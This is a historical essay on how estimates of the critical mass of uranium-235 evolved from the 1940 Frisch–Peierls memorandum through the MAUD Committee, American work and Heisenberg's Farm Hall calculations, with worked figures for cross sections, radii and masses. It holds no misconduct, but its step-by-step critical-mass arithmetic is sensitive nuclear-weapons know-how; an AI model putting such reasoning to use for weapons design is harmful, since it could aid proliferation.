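The result astonished both men. Peierls said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that they would have guessed tons, because those were the quantities that came up with natural uranium. He then worked out roughly how much energy such a small sphere would release, and later recalled that the answer staggered them. Frisch wrote in his memoirs that when they put this together with his estimate of how quickly uranium-235 could be separated, they "stared at each other" and realized that an atomic bomb might be possible after all.

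Frisch and Peierls told the government that a bomb could match about a thousand tons of dynamite, and suggested about a kilogram of uranium-235 as a suitable size. They said they had too little experience with large chemical plants to estimate the cost of separating the uranium-235 reliably, but called it "certainly not prohibitive" and thought separation might take several months in the most favourable circumstances. In conversation they agreed that the weapon would be worth having even if the plant cost as much as a battleship. Peierls later called this a great understatement.

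Frisch and Peierls ended the non-technical part by assessing how reliable their conclusions were. They wrote that most rested on facts that recent research had established very safely, and that the only uncertainty was the critical size. They were "fairly confident" that it was roughly a pound, but this estimate relied on theoretical ideas that nobody had confirmed. If the true size was appreciably larger, building a bomb would be harder. Separating a small amount of uranium would settle the question, and they recommended taking immediate steps to do so. Meanwhile, other experiments could strongly support the estimate without proving it.

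The warning was honest and identified the right quantity, but an official reading it would have had no idea how large the error might be. The same calculation would have given about 75 grams if the cross section had been 20 barns instead of 10, and nearly 5 kilograms if it had been 5. "Roughly a pound or so" suggests an error of perhaps half a pound either way, which is far more precision than a guessed cross section could support.

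They were also generous about which conclusions they treated as safe. In the technical part, they conceded that nobody had observed how uranium-235 behaves when fast neutrons hit it. Both their estimate of the bomb's size and their claim that the reaction would be explosive depended on this behavior. The claim about an explosion turned out to be correct, but in March 1940 it rested on the same kind of theoretical argument as the size estimate.

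Frisch and Peierls didn't wait for better evidence because all the theoretical data they had used were in print, and they thought it quite conceivable that Germany was already working on a bomb. Frisch later explained that they hadn't kept quiet because Britain was at war and the idea seemed obvious enough for German scientists to have had it too. They gave the paper to Marcus Oliphant, the head of their department, who sent it to the government's scientific advisers. The advisers set up a committee to test the idea.

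As Frisch and Peierls remarked, the data they needed were already published. Peierls's formula, Bohr and Wheeler's analysis, the neutron counts and the Paris measurement all dated from 1939. Anyone could have combined them that autumn to arrive at about 600 grams, but no one had asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

### A changed question and a corrected number

Perrin's 40 tons and the 600 grams of Frisch and Peierls are estimates of the critical mass of different materials. Perrin's figure, as Reed points out, was for natural uranium oxide, while Frisch and Peierls's was for uranium-235. The second estimate therefore doesn't correct the first, and Perrin could have accepted it without changing his own paper.

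Frisch and Peierls rejected Perrin's estimate of 40 tons for natural uranium because they concluded that no amount of it would be critical, so no amount of work on Perrin's problem would have brought the answer down to a pound.

Better mathematics also contributed little. Perrin's approximations were rougher than Peierls's, but both men described the same balance between neutrons that fission produces and neutrons that escape. Peierls's formulas and diffusion theory give critical radii that differ by only a few per cent. Such improvements can change a critical mass by a fraction, or perhaps by a factor of two, but the estimate fell from 40 tons to 600 grams, a factor of about 67,000.

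We can split that factor into two parts using the modern critical mass of 46 kilograms. If Frisch and Peierls had answered their question correctly, the figure would have fallen from 40 tons to 46 kilograms, a factor of about 870, because they considered a different material and kept the neutrons fast. The further fall from 46 kilograms to 600 grams, a factor of about 77, was an error, mainly because the guessed cross section was too large. Changing the question therefore accounts for nearly three of the almost five orders of magnitude, and the error accounts for the rest. This split depends on Perrin's starting figure, which was not correct for any material. Still, none of the fall came from finding that Perrin had overestimated the critical mass of the material he was studying.

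The later revision of the 600-gram estimate corrected an error. Physicists were still considering fast neutrons in the same isotope, but they measured the cross sections properly and used them to calculate a new value.

A government would probably not have cared about this distinction. An official in 1940 wanted to know how much material a bomb would take, in whatever form, and the best available answer had fallen from tons to about a pound. But that answer depends on the easiest of all possible methods, so it can fall suddenly when someone thinks of a new method, even if every existing estimate is sound. Before February 1940, nobody had calculated the amount needed for the method that turned out to matter. Peierls would have guessed tons, but only by carrying over an intuition from natural uranium to uranium-235.

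Perrin's figure was also for a raw material that a chemical company could supply, while the 600 grams were the product of a separation process that did not yet exist on any useful scale. Only one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, so 600 grams would require at least 84 kilograms of natural uranium, and the true critical mass at least six and a half tons.

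## How wrong was the 600 gram figure, and how was it corrected?

The 600 grams that Frisch and Peierls calculated in March 1940 was too low by a factor of about 77, since the modern figure for the critical mass of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms. Their radius was too small by a factor of only about four (2.1 centimetres instead of about 8.3), which made the volume too small by a factor of a little over 60. The remaining factor of about 1.25 comes from the density of the metal, which is about 19 grams per cubic centimetre rather than the 15 they assumed.

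Reed attributes the underestimate to the fission cross section, which Frisch and Peierls guessed was 10 barns, when the best modern value is about 1.2. This was the main cause, but on its own it would have made the mass too low by a factor of more than 500, so other errors must have partly offset this one.

### Why the cross section mattered so much

Frisch and Peierls ignored scattering, so the fission cross section alone determined their mean free path. Because the critical mass grows with the cube of that path, an eightfold error in the cross section would change their estimate by a factor of 512.

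Their calculation is short enough to repeat with the modern cross section and everything else unchanged. The mean free path becomes

1 / (3.84 × 10²² × 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 21.7 cm.

The critical radius is 0.8 times this, or about 17 centimetres, and a sphere of that radius with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre weighs about 330 kilograms. If they had guessed the fission cross section correctly and changed nothing else, their answer would have been about seven times too high.

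### The errors that pushed the other way

Leaving out scattering raised the estimate. As Mark Chadwick explains, collisions of every kind make it harder for neutrons to escape, so a smaller sphere can be critical.

In the Manhattan Project's formula, the critical radius depends on two distances. One is how far a neutron travels on average before it causes a fission, about 17 centimetres in uranium-235. The other is how far it travels before any collision that changes its course appreciably, about 4 centimetres. The radius is roughly proportional to the square root of their product. Ignoring scattering means using 17 centimetres for both, which makes the calculated sphere too large.

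Frisch and Peierls also assumed too low a density and slightly too few neutrons per fission, and both errors raised their estimate of the critical mass. The table starts with the result of the Manhattan Project formula for their inputs, then shows how it changes as each input is corrected in turn. Mark Chadwick calculated the first and last values, and the values between them come from the same formula.

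| Inputs | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| All as in the 1940 memorandum | 0.44 kg |
| Fission cross section corrected from 10 to 1.24 barns | about 230 kg |
| Scattering included as well | about 135 kg |
| Density corrected from 15 to 18.9 g/cm³ as well | about 85 kg |
| Neutrons per fission corrected from 2.3 to 2.57 as well | 55 kg |

The last value is above 46 kilograms because the formula overestimates the mass by about 20%, as a full computer simulation with the same nuclear data shows. The intermediate steps are rough because the formula relies on diffusion theory, which Reed points out is strictly valid only for a lump much larger than the mean free paths, and that condition fails without scattering. The size of some steps also depends on the order of the corrections. Still, the guessed cross section made the mass about 500 times too low, while the other three errors together made it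 about four times too high.

A more careful calculation with the same guessed cross-section would therefore have been further from the truth. With the right density and number of neutrons per fission, but still 10 barns and no scattering, the formula gives only about 150 grams.

Frisch and Peierls probably also used a cross section for all collisions as the cross section for fission. Leaving scattering out of the formula raised their estimate by less than a factor of two, but counting scattering as fission would account for most of the error that lowered it.

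### Was 10 barns a reasonable guess?

A measurement already in print implied a far smaller cross section. Merle Tuve, at the Carnegie Institution of Washington, had bombarded natural uranium with neutrons of 0.6 million electron volts and found a fission cross section of 0.003 barns. Neutrons of that energy hardly ever split uranium-238, so nearly all the fissions must have been in uranium-235, which makes up about one atom in 140. The cross section of uranium-235 was therefore about 140 times as large, or 0.4 barns.

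Frisch and Peierls knew Bohr and Wheeler's 1939 paper on fission, which reported Tuve's result, so Mark Chadwick finds it strange that they seemed unaware of the measurement. When James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, read their memorandum, he noticed that it conflicted with Tuve's result and realized that the critical mass had to be larger than they thought.

James Chadwick also suspected that Tuve's value was too low. A uranium nucleus has a geometric cross section, the area it would present if it were a solid ball, of about 1.7 barns, and Tuve's 0.4 barns seemed too small by comparison. Chadwick remembered that Bohr expected fission cross sections not to exceed the geometric one, which is correct for fast neutrons. On that argument, the fission cross section was between 0.4 and 1.7 barns and could not be 10. The modern value at Tuve's energy is about 1.1 barns.

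Pearson defends the guess as not unreasonable at the time. Reed considers Peierls's method sound and attributes the problem to the input. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* severely criticizes both cross-section assumptions, because the scattering cross section was known to be large and the fission cross section far below 10 barns.

The severe verdict is right about the physics, and Frisch and Peierls could have noticed a problem from Bohr's limit even if they had missed Tuve's number. But "known" overstates how well the fission cross section was established in 1940, since the value rested on very little data and Tuve's result was too low by a factor of nearly three. Using Tuve's value would not have corrected their estimate either. In their calculation, 0.4 barns gives a critical mass of about nine tons, almost 200 times too high, and including scattering would still have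 given over a ton. A physicist who had searched the literature more thoroughly might well have concluded that a bomb was impractical and never written to the government.

The 2026 paper also describes both assumptions as "vastly optimistic". Frisch used the same words in a 1967 interview, but only about the fission cross section, and for that they are fair. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that he thought so in 1940. Leaving out scattering was by itself a pessimistic choice, because it raised the estimated critical mass.

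Pearson's more lenient judgement is easier to accept for the reasoning than for the number. Theory suggested that a uranium-235 nucleus would usually split once it had absorbed a neutron, but not that it would absorb neutrons over an area six times its own size.

### The first measurements, 1940 to 1941

The British government set up the MAUD Committee to test the idea. The committee needed an accurate value for uranium-235's fission cross section, but no laboratory had enough of the separated isotope to measure it.

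Physicists therefore used Tuve's method. They bombarded natural uranium with neutrons below one million electron volts, where uranium-238 hardly splits, counted the fissions and attributed them to uranium-235. Frisch and Ernest Titterton did this at Birmingham in 1940, before Frisch moved to Liverpool in August. Their radioactive source emitted neutrons of 0.2 to 1 million electron volts, and they found a fission cross-section of 2.3 barns. James Chadwick later called it the first reasonable measurement, though "still very rough".

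By coincidence, this result would have brought the original estimate very close to the true value. With 2.3 barns in place of 10, Frisch and Peierls's calculation gives about 47 kilograms. The new cross section was still nearly twice the true one, but the calculation also ignored scattering and used too low a density and too few neutrons per fission, and these errors nearly cancelled the first.

That autumn James Chadwick, Frisch and their colleagues used the Liverpool cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to produce neutrons of better-defined energy. They measured uranium-235's fission cross section as 2.1 barns at 0.35 million electron volts and 1.5 at 0.8 million. The modern values are 1.2 and 1.1. At Cambridge, Egon Bretscher used neutrons of about 1.8 million electron volts, closer to the average energy of neutrons from fission, but at that energy most of the fissions in his sample were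 in uranium-238. He could establish only that the cross section of uranium-235 was below 2.8 barns, and concluded that a better measurement would require uranium enriched in that isotope.

In the summer of 1941, the MAUD Committee reported a most likely critical mass of 9 kilograms and a pessimistic value of 43 kilograms. It treated scattering much better than the memorandum had. The committee explained that about half of the total cross section measured for fast neutrons came from diffraction, which deflects neutrons only slightly as they pass a nucleus and has little effect on the critical size. Excluding diffraction reduced the cross section from 7–10 barns to 3.5–5 barns. The committee used 5 barns for its most likely case, and the modern value is 4.85.

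The 9 kilogram estimate was still five times too low, which Reed attributes to optimistic parameters. The committee assumed a fission cross section of 2 barns and three neutrons per fission, but the modern values are about 1.24 barns and 2.57 neutrons. In the Manhattan Project formula, correcting the cross section roughly triples the mass, and correcting the number of neutrons nearly doubles it again. The neutron correction matters more than the drop from 3 to 2.57 suggests, because the formula depends on the number of neutrons minus one, which falls from 2 to 1.57.

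The pessimistic case shows how sensitive the calculation remained to its inputs. The committee lowered the fission cross section from 2 barns to 1.5, the neutrons per fission from 3 to 2.5, and the cross section for collisions from 5 barns to 3.5. No reduction exceeded 30%, but together they raised the critical mass almost fivefold.

The committee also proposed how much uranium a bomb should contain, which *The atomic bomb* (2026) gives as about 11 kilograms, or 25 pounds. People sometimes mistake this for the British estimate of the critical mass. Because the committee's most likely value for the critical mass was too low, the 11 kilograms was too low as well.

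### The American estimates

A US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the physicist Arthur Compton reported on uranium three times in 1941. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, requested the third report on the day he described the British findings to President Roosevelt. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), Bush told Compton that he had received a communication from Britain about the technical aspects of bombs. The third report was therefore not a wholly independent check on the British one.

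Compton submitted the report on 17 November. It gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms, which Mark Chadwick treats as a range for the critical mass, although Compton's wording was about the mass needed for an explosion under suitable conditions. The report attributed the width of the range mainly to poor measurements of how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons. It added that the exact size within these limits was not of major importance, because a larger bomb would also be more destructive.

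Three months later, at Compton's request, Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer reexamined the problem and estimated 5 kilograms, which was further from the truth than the British figure. In March 1943 the physicist Richard Tolman estimated 30 kilograms, plus or minus 15. In April, Robert Serber's lectures to new arrivals at Los Alamos and Oppenheimer's opening paper at a conference there both gave about 60 kilograms.

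| Date | Estimate by | Critical mass | Range given | Amount for a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg | – | about 1 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee | 9 kg | 9 to 43 kg | about 11 kg (25 lb) |
| November 1941 | Compton's committee | – | 2 to 100 kg | – |
| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 kg | – | – |
| March 1943 | Tolman | 30 kg | 15 to 45 kg | – |
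| April 1943 | Serber and Oppenheimer, Los Alamos | 60 kg | – | – |
| 1945 | Los Alamos experiments | 50.8 kg | 48.3 to 53.3 kg | – |
| Modern value | Chadwick | 46.4 kg | 44.7 to 48.1 kg | – |

Better mathematics changed the estimate more in 1943 than it had in 1940. With the Los Alamos inputs, simple diffusion theory gave 200 kilograms, and a more exact treatment of the region near the surface reduced this to 60. The arithmetic was inexact, however. Mark Chadwick put Oppenheimer's stated inputs into Oppenheimer's stated formula and got 77 kilograms.

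The 60 kilogram estimate was also close to the true value partly by luck. Oppenheimer used a fission cross section that was too high, 1.5 barns, and a number of neutrons per fission that was too low, 2.2, so the two errors largely cancelled. Estimates overshot because the accepted number of neutrons per fission fell from 3, which the MAUD Committee had thought most likely, to 2.2 or even 2, while the accepted cross section came down from 10 barns to about 2 and then to about 1.5. Later in 1943, the Los Alamos theorist Hans Bethe used 2 neutrons per fission and calculated 83 kilograms. The scientists' spirits rose and fell with these revisions, because each one changed how much uranium-235 the separation plants had to produce.

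### The measurements that narrowed the range

Nearly all the early measurements of the fission cross section were too high. Physicists had difficulty working out how many neutrons had struck the sample, and underestimating that number makes each neutron seem more likely to cause a fission than it is. Stray neutrons of higher energy also split some of the uranium-238 in the sample. In 1942 a group at the Carnegie Institution found 1.1 barns, exactly the modern value for the energy they used, but other physicists distrusted the result because the group's beam contained such stray neutrons.

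The first of two changes that reduced the errors was a source that produced neutrons of nearly a single energy. Physicists at the University of Wisconsin made these neutrons by firing protons from an electrostatic accelerator at lithium, and they used both natural and enriched uranium as targets. In April 1943 the group reported two values for the cross section at 0.53 million electron volts, 1.66 and 1.22 barns, compared with a modern value of 1.13. Los Alamos took over the accelerators and many of the people.

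The second was a better way of counting neutrons. The Los Alamos physicists placed a thin film containing hydrogen in the same beam as the uranium and counted the protons that neutrons knocked out of it. They had measured the hydrogen cross section accurately, so they could calculate from the proton count how many neutrons had passed through. By 1944 they had a fission cross section of 1.33 barns at one million electron volts, about 10% above the modern value. Other groups there measured the average number of neutrons released when a slow neutron causes a fission to within about 2%, and confirmed that it was almost the same for fast neutrons.

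In 1945 Los Alamos finally had enough enriched uranium to measure criticality more directly. Physicists observed how neutrons multiplied in amounts below the critical mass and extrapolated to the mass that would sustain a chain reaction. This gave 50.8 kilograms for a bare sphere, which was only 9% too high, whereas a calculation from that year's best cross sections still gives 66 kilograms.

### Did the ranges contain the true value?

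Of the three wartime ranges that preceded the 1945 experiments, only Compton's contained the modern value of 46 kilograms, and its upper limit was fifty times its lower one. The MAUD Committee's range ended just short of that value, at 43 kilograms, as did Tolman's, at 45. Mark Chadwick reasonably calls both estimates good for their time. Even the 1945 experiments missed the modern value by nearly 4.5 kilograms, although their stated error was only 2.5 kilograms either way.

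The MAUD Committee's upper limit was close to 46 kilograms because two errors in its pessimistic case offset each other. The fission cross section was too high, and the cross section for other collisions was too low. With the correct fission cross section and the committee's other pessimistic inputs, the formula gives about 72 kilograms.

Tolman's range was too narrow given what was known in early 1943. Mark Chadwick calculated the critical mass from the measurements available when Los Alamos opened, and got 60 kilograms with a range of 27 to 270. The range extends much further upwards than downwards because critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross sections. Halving all the cross sections multiplies the mass by eight, but raising them by half reduces it only to about 30% of its original value. An error of "plus or minus 15 kilograms" is symmetric, so it excludes most of the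 higher masses consistent with the measurements.

The physicists were much more certain that a bomb would work than of its size. James Chadwick told two American visitors in October 1941 that pure uranium-235 had a 99% chance of producing an explosive reaction, although his committee's figures for the critical mass differed by a factor of nearly five.

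## Why did others not make the same revision?

By the summer of 1941, when Britain's MAUD Committee put the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 9 kilograms, German physicists had been working on uranium for nearly two years. They left no calculation of how much of the pure isotope a bomb would need. American physicists had spent about as long, mostly studying reactors. Yet everything Frisch and Peierls used in their estimate was already in print.

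Historians have argued most about Germany, because the leading theorist of its uranium project was Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. After the war, hidden microphones recorded him estimating that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235. Eight days later, he gave a critical radius of a few centimetres.

### What Heisenberg told the German army

In September 1939 the German Army Ordnance Office recruited Heisenberg and other physicists to find out whether fission had military uses. Heisenberg answered with a two-part report, dated 6 December 1939 and 29 February 1940. He finished the second part around the time Frisch asked Peierls what a quantity of pure uranium-235 would do.

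Nearly all of the report is about reactors, with only two of its 41 pages mentioning explosives. Heisenberg concluded that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives several powers of ten stronger than existing ones, and that the explosion "can only occur in almost pure U 235" (quoted in Popp and de Klerk, 2023, *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*). Frisch and Peierls chose the same material. Heisenberg did not say how much of it a bomb would need.

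Heisenberg was right about the material for the wrong reason. He argued that even a little uranium-238 would capture the neutrons at its resonance energy of about 25 electron volts. But in a bomb, neutrons cause new fissions long before they slow down that far. Popp and de Klerk conclude that he had not yet recognized that a bomb needs fast neutrons.

Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, draw the opposite conclusion. They think anyone who asked for nearly pure uranium-235 must have had fast neutrons in mind, because it contains nothing that would slow them much. But Heisenberg's stated reason for asking was the resonance, which matters only for neutrons that have already slowed down, and this supports Popp and de Klerk.

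In May 1940 Paul Müller, a theorist on the project, wrote a report on using uranium as an explosive. His design called for at least 70% more atoms of uranium-235 than of uranium-238, with water to slow the neutrons. Such a device would have been a reactor running out of control, and Frisch and Peierls had explained two months earlier why it would make a poor bomb.

Heisenberg had the mathematics to find the critical mass. His formula for the critical radius of a bare sphere has the same form as the one Perrin used in May 1939, and a thick surrounding layer halves the radius. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, points out that the formula applies equally to a reactor and a bomb. Heisenberg had imagined a neutron source at the centre of his reactor. A bomb has no such source, but the source makes no difference at the critical radius. McCauley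 thinks Heisenberg misinterpreted this part of his result.

Meyer and Schwarz show how short the remaining calculation was. Heisenberg's report lists a cross section of 6 barns for fast neutrons scattering in natural uranium, which gives a mean free path of 3.4 centimetres. They assume, much as Frisch and Peierls did, that nearly every collision causes a fission, and that each fission releases two neutrons. The critical radius with a surrounding layer is then about 3.1 centimetres, and the mass is 2.3 kilograms. This estimate would have been far too low, but the army would have learned from it that a bomb might need kilograms of material.

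Reed finds Heisenberg's misunderstanding even more remarkable because Peierls's general formula had been in print since October 1939. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who annotated the Farm Hall transcripts, was also surprised. In *Heisenberg and the critical mass* (2002), he wrote that Heisenberg came within a step of the answer but never studied pure uranium-235.

### Two answers at Farm Hall

After Germany's defeat, the British held Heisenberg and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August 1945, the scientists heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima.

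Heisenberg did not believe it. According to the transcript, which Meyer and Schwarz quote, he could imagine that the Americans had ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. (Meyer and Schwarz suspect that "ten" is a mistake for "two".) Otto Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that a bomb needed 50 kilograms and now said two tons. Heisenberg answered that he would rather not commit himself, but that the mean free paths were "pretty big".

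The BBC's nine o'clock news convinced Heisenberg that the bomb was real. Later that evening Hahn asked him how it worked. Heisenberg explained, correctly, that fast neutrons in uranium-235 each produce two more, and then estimated the size of the bomb.

Heisenberg started from the number of fissions he wanted. Eighty doublings turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in 400 grams of uranium-235. He took a neutron's mean free path between collisions to be 6 centimetres. Because the neutron sets off in a random direction after each collision, it follows a random walk, and after eighty steps it is typically only √80, or about nine, steps from where it began. Heisenberg therefore took the radius of the lump to be nine steps, or about 54 centimetres. He said it would weigh "about a ton", but Bernstein later corrected the arithmetic to about 13 tons, more than 250 times the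 modern critical mass.

The argument overestimates the critical radius because it requires a lump so large that a neutron and most of its descendants would still be inside after eighty generations. Such a lump would certainly explode, but so would a much smaller one, because a chain reaction can lose many of its neutrons and still grow. Suppose each fission releases two neutrons, a third of all neutrons escape and the rest cause fissions. Each generation is then a third larger than the one before, and the number of neutrons reaches 10²⁴ after about 190 generations instead of 80. The critical radius is the radius at which escape just cancels production, and it does not depend on how many generations the explosion needs.

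Heisenberg's figure of 54 centimetres was therefore an upper bound, much like the yard-wide mass of uranium-235 that Wendell Furry gave in 1939. But Heisenberg presented his figure as the amount a bomb needs.

Better nuclear data would not have corrected Heisenberg's estimate or exposed the flaw in his random-walk argument. If he had used the mean free path of 3.4 centimetres that follows from his own 1939 report, the argument would still have given a radius of about 30 centimetres and a mass of over two tons. Frisch and Peierls had the right condition for a chain reaction but an inaccurate cross section, so new measurements could correct their answer.

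On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture on the bomb, and this time he correctly balanced the neutrons that escape against those that fission produces. He calculated a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres for a fission cross section of 2.5 barns and 13.7 centimetres for 0.5 barns, and he thought the true value lay between these limits.

Both radii are for a sphere with a surrounding layer, so they are not directly comparable with the 46 kilograms for a bare sphere. Meyer and Schwarz calculate the masses as 19 and 205 kilograms, although Heisenberg gave 16 for the smaller sphere. *Getting even with Heisenberg* (Landsman, 2002) gives the Allied scientists' result as 15 to 60 kilograms, depending on the surrounding layer. Heisenberg's range was wide, but it overlapped the Allied one. According to McCauley, Heisenberg used the same formula he had derived for a reactor in 1939.

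### Tons or kilograms?

In his 1998 book on Heisenberg and the Nazi bomb project, the historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued that the estimate of 6 August showed what Heisenberg had believed all along. According to Rose, Heisenberg had made the same mistake in 1940, believed for the rest of the war that the critical mass was measured in tons, and therefore never recommended an all-out effort. Landsman, who reviewed the book, explains the psychological part of the argument, which is that Heisenberg produced the wrong calculation with little apparent thought, as if it were familiar, but needed a week of intense work to arrive at the right one.

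Meyer and Schwarz reply that Rose misread the 1939 report. In it, Heisenberg compared the number of neutrons escaping from a uranium sphere with the number emitted by a source at its centre. Rose took the second number to be the neutrons that fission produces inside the uranium. He concluded that Heisenberg wanted production to exceed escape by a large margin, which would lead naturally to the huge sphere given by the random-walk argument. Under Heisenberg's definition, the ratio of escaping neutrons to source neutrons rises without limit as the sphere approaches a certain radius, which correctly describes how a sphere reaches criticality.

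Their correction removes Rose's main link between the 1939 report and the random walk, but Meyer and Schwarz concede that there is no hard evidence that Heisenberg extended his theory to a bomb. They still argue that he knew during the war that the critical mass was a matter of kilograms. The evidence on both sides is patchy.

| Date | Amount of uranium-235 | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
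| Probably late 1941 | "A few kilograms" | Memoir of the physicist Manfred von Ardenne | Written long afterwards, with the year given as 1940 |
| February 1942 | 10 to 100 kg | Army Ordnance report | Unsigned, and may refer to plutonium |
| June 1942 | The size of a pineapple | Postwar memories of a meeting with Albert Speer | Witnesses remembered different words |
| Some time before August 1945 | 50 kg | Hahn's question at Farm Hall | A single remark, from memory |
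| 6 August 1945 | One to ten tons | Recording | May have been improvised |
| 14 August 1945 | 16 kg upwards | Recording | Made when Heisenberg knew that a bomb had worked |

The Army Ordnance report matters most because it is the only wartime document among the evidence for an estimate in kilograms. The 144-page report summarizes the German work since 1939. Mark Walker, the historian who wrote the standard studies of the project, holds that Heisenberg must have been responsible for the estimate, whoever wrote it down. In *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, a letter to *Nature*, Logan (1999) objected that the small mass is a bracketed speculation about plutonium, and that the main text describes an unworkable reactor bomb weighing many tons.

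Landsman thinks the estimate probably refers to plutonium, but that this does not resolve the puzzle. Plutonium's critical mass is about a third of uranium-235's, and fission theory gave physicists reason to expect the two materials to behave alike. Anyone who estimated 10 to 100 kilograms for one had little reason to estimate several tons for the other. But the estimate seems not to have been based on a calculation. Landsman describes its origin as unknown, and Popp and de Klerk note that the report's short chapter on explosives cites none of the project's secret papers.

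If Heisenberg knew the critical mass was in kilograms, it is hard to see why he told Hahn something else. Meyer and Schwarz suggest that he wanted a simple picture for a chemist who did not know nuclear theory. They also suggest that he was hiding his knowledge in case the British were listening, because he hoped to use German research in bargaining later.

Neither explanation is convincing. A simple picture need not make the mass hundreds of times too large, and Heisenberg gave 54 centimetres as the actual size of the lump. A month earlier he had laughed at the idea that the British might have installed microphones. Sir Charles Frank, who published the transcripts, found no sign that the prisoners tried to feed their captors information. Once Heisenberg accepted that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb, he had little to gain by hiding how much uranium it needed.

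Several physicists prefer the simpler explanation that Heisenberg had never done the calculation. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, took the Farm Hall recordings as evidence that in 1945 Heisenberg did not know how to calculate a critical mass, and so had not worked on bombs. Popp and de Klerk agree. Bernstein told Meyer and Schwarz in 2009 that he had long been sure Heisenberg could have calculated it but did not, although the smaller number that Hahn remembered still puzzled him. Even Gottstein (2016), a former colleague who defends Heisenberg in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts*, says Heisenberg refrained from calculating a precise value. Walker, who rates the German physicists' understanding more highly, attributed the confusion at Farm Hall to a temporary lapse.

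The simpler explanation, that Heisenberg never worked out the critical mass, fits the evidence best. He could then have repeated someone else's figure of 50 kilograms one year and improvised a figure of two tons in another. This would account for Hahn's surprise, which Rose has trouble explaining, and for the random-walk argument, which Meyer and Schwarz can explain only by supposing that Heisenberg did not mean it. If so, he had no settled belief about the critical mass for historians to discover.

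### Why nobody in Germany checked

Heisenberg had a reason not to pursue the question of critical mass. According to Popp and de Klerk, he called it "great luck" that a bomb needed pure uranium-235, because producing it would take an enormous technical effort, if anyone could do it at all. Bohr had reasoned the same way in 1939. It hardly mattered whether a bomb took kilograms or tons if Germany could not separate the isotopes on an industrial scale.

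In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) agree with Heisenberg that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war. They add that nobody asked the German physicists for anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. In December 1941 Army Ordnance decided to concentrate on weapons that would be ready within about nine months, and gave up control of the project the following year.

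The way the project worked also made mistakes hard to catch. It employed fewer than a hundred people, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and Army Ordnance restricted the circulation of secret reports even among them. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Allied investigation of the German work, thought Heisenberg's colleagues admired him too much to question his ideas openly. No German physicist tested Heisenberg's report as James Chadwick had tested the memorandum in Britain. The report gave no critical mass to dispute, and Popp and colleagues find that the project did no work on fast neutrons in uranium-235.

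Popp and de Klerk go further, arguing that the scientists deliberately avoided progress so as not to interest politicians in a bomb. They infer this largely from work the scientists left undone, such as building cyclotrons and studying plutonium. But low priority and lack of interest would have left the same gaps. Walker (2014) writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede* that Heisenberg and his closest colleagues certainly knew that their work on reactors and isotope separation was leading them toward a bomb. According to Popp and colleagues, Walker leaves readers of his most recent book to decide whether such work counts as trying to build one.

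The missing calculation also explains less than Rose claimed. Landsman accepts that Heisenberg did not know how to work out the critical mass during the war, but doubts that this was the main reason Germany had no bomb. The Allies succeeded with firm government support, almost unlimited industrial resources and an exceptional concentration of scientists, and Germany had none of these. Landsman adds that James Conant, one of the leaders of the American project, wrote an official history of it in 1943 that does not mention the critical mass.

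### The United States and the Soviet Union

American physicists were much better placed than the Germans. They had nine of the world's fourteen cyclotrons in 1939, many of the refugees from Europe, and Merle Tuve's measurement of fission by fast neutrons, which Frisch and Peierls had missed. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they were also in touch with the MAUD Committee from the autumn of 1940.

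Arthur Compton's committee still discussed bombs that used slow neutrons in its first report to the government, in May 1941. Popp and colleagues call this a strange oversight. Fast neutrons came up in the second report, in July, when the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote about the newly discovered plutonium.

One reason was that the American programme had grown out of Szilard and Fermi's plans for a reactor. Smyth records that a meeting in June 1940 recommended further measurements of nuclear constants and experiments with lattices of uranium and carbon. Over the next eight months, most of the effort went into measuring the constants. This work was sensible preparation for a reactor, but it left the explosive reaction in pure uranium-235 largely unexamined.

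Ord says that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb of uranium-235 for two years. This fairly describes its plans, but American physicists were also considering masses well below a ton. In the summer of 1940 they quoted a range of one to a hundred kilograms, which had hardly narrowed by Compton's third report in November 1941.

The British sent their better estimate to Washington in the MAUD report, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Marcus Oliphant, who had been the first to receive Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Lawrence about the British results directly, and the two men pressed the case in Washington.

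The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton began analysing uranium chain reactions in 1939. Ord, following the historian David Holloway, says the Soviet programme was the only one besides the British that definitely worked out for itself that a bomb needs fast neutrons. Ord does not give a Soviet figure for the critical mass.

Soviet physicists had got further than the Americans on the central point of physics, but they lacked the means to turn this insight into a large project. After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government gave the work a much lower priority, and when it revived the programme in 1943 it assigned about 20 scientists. The country was also short of uranium.

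### Why the question stayed closed

Physicists in Germany and the United States had the theory to answer the question that Frisch put to Peierls, but they did not take it up. The Germans thought that separating the isotopes was too difficult for the answer to matter. The Americans were busy with reactors and accepted a range for the critical mass that ran from an amount a person could carry to an amount that might never be produced.

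An upper bound such as Heisenberg's 54 centimetres can remain in use for a long time in these conditions. It becomes misleading when someone treats it as an estimate and nobody has calculated a lower figure to compare it with.

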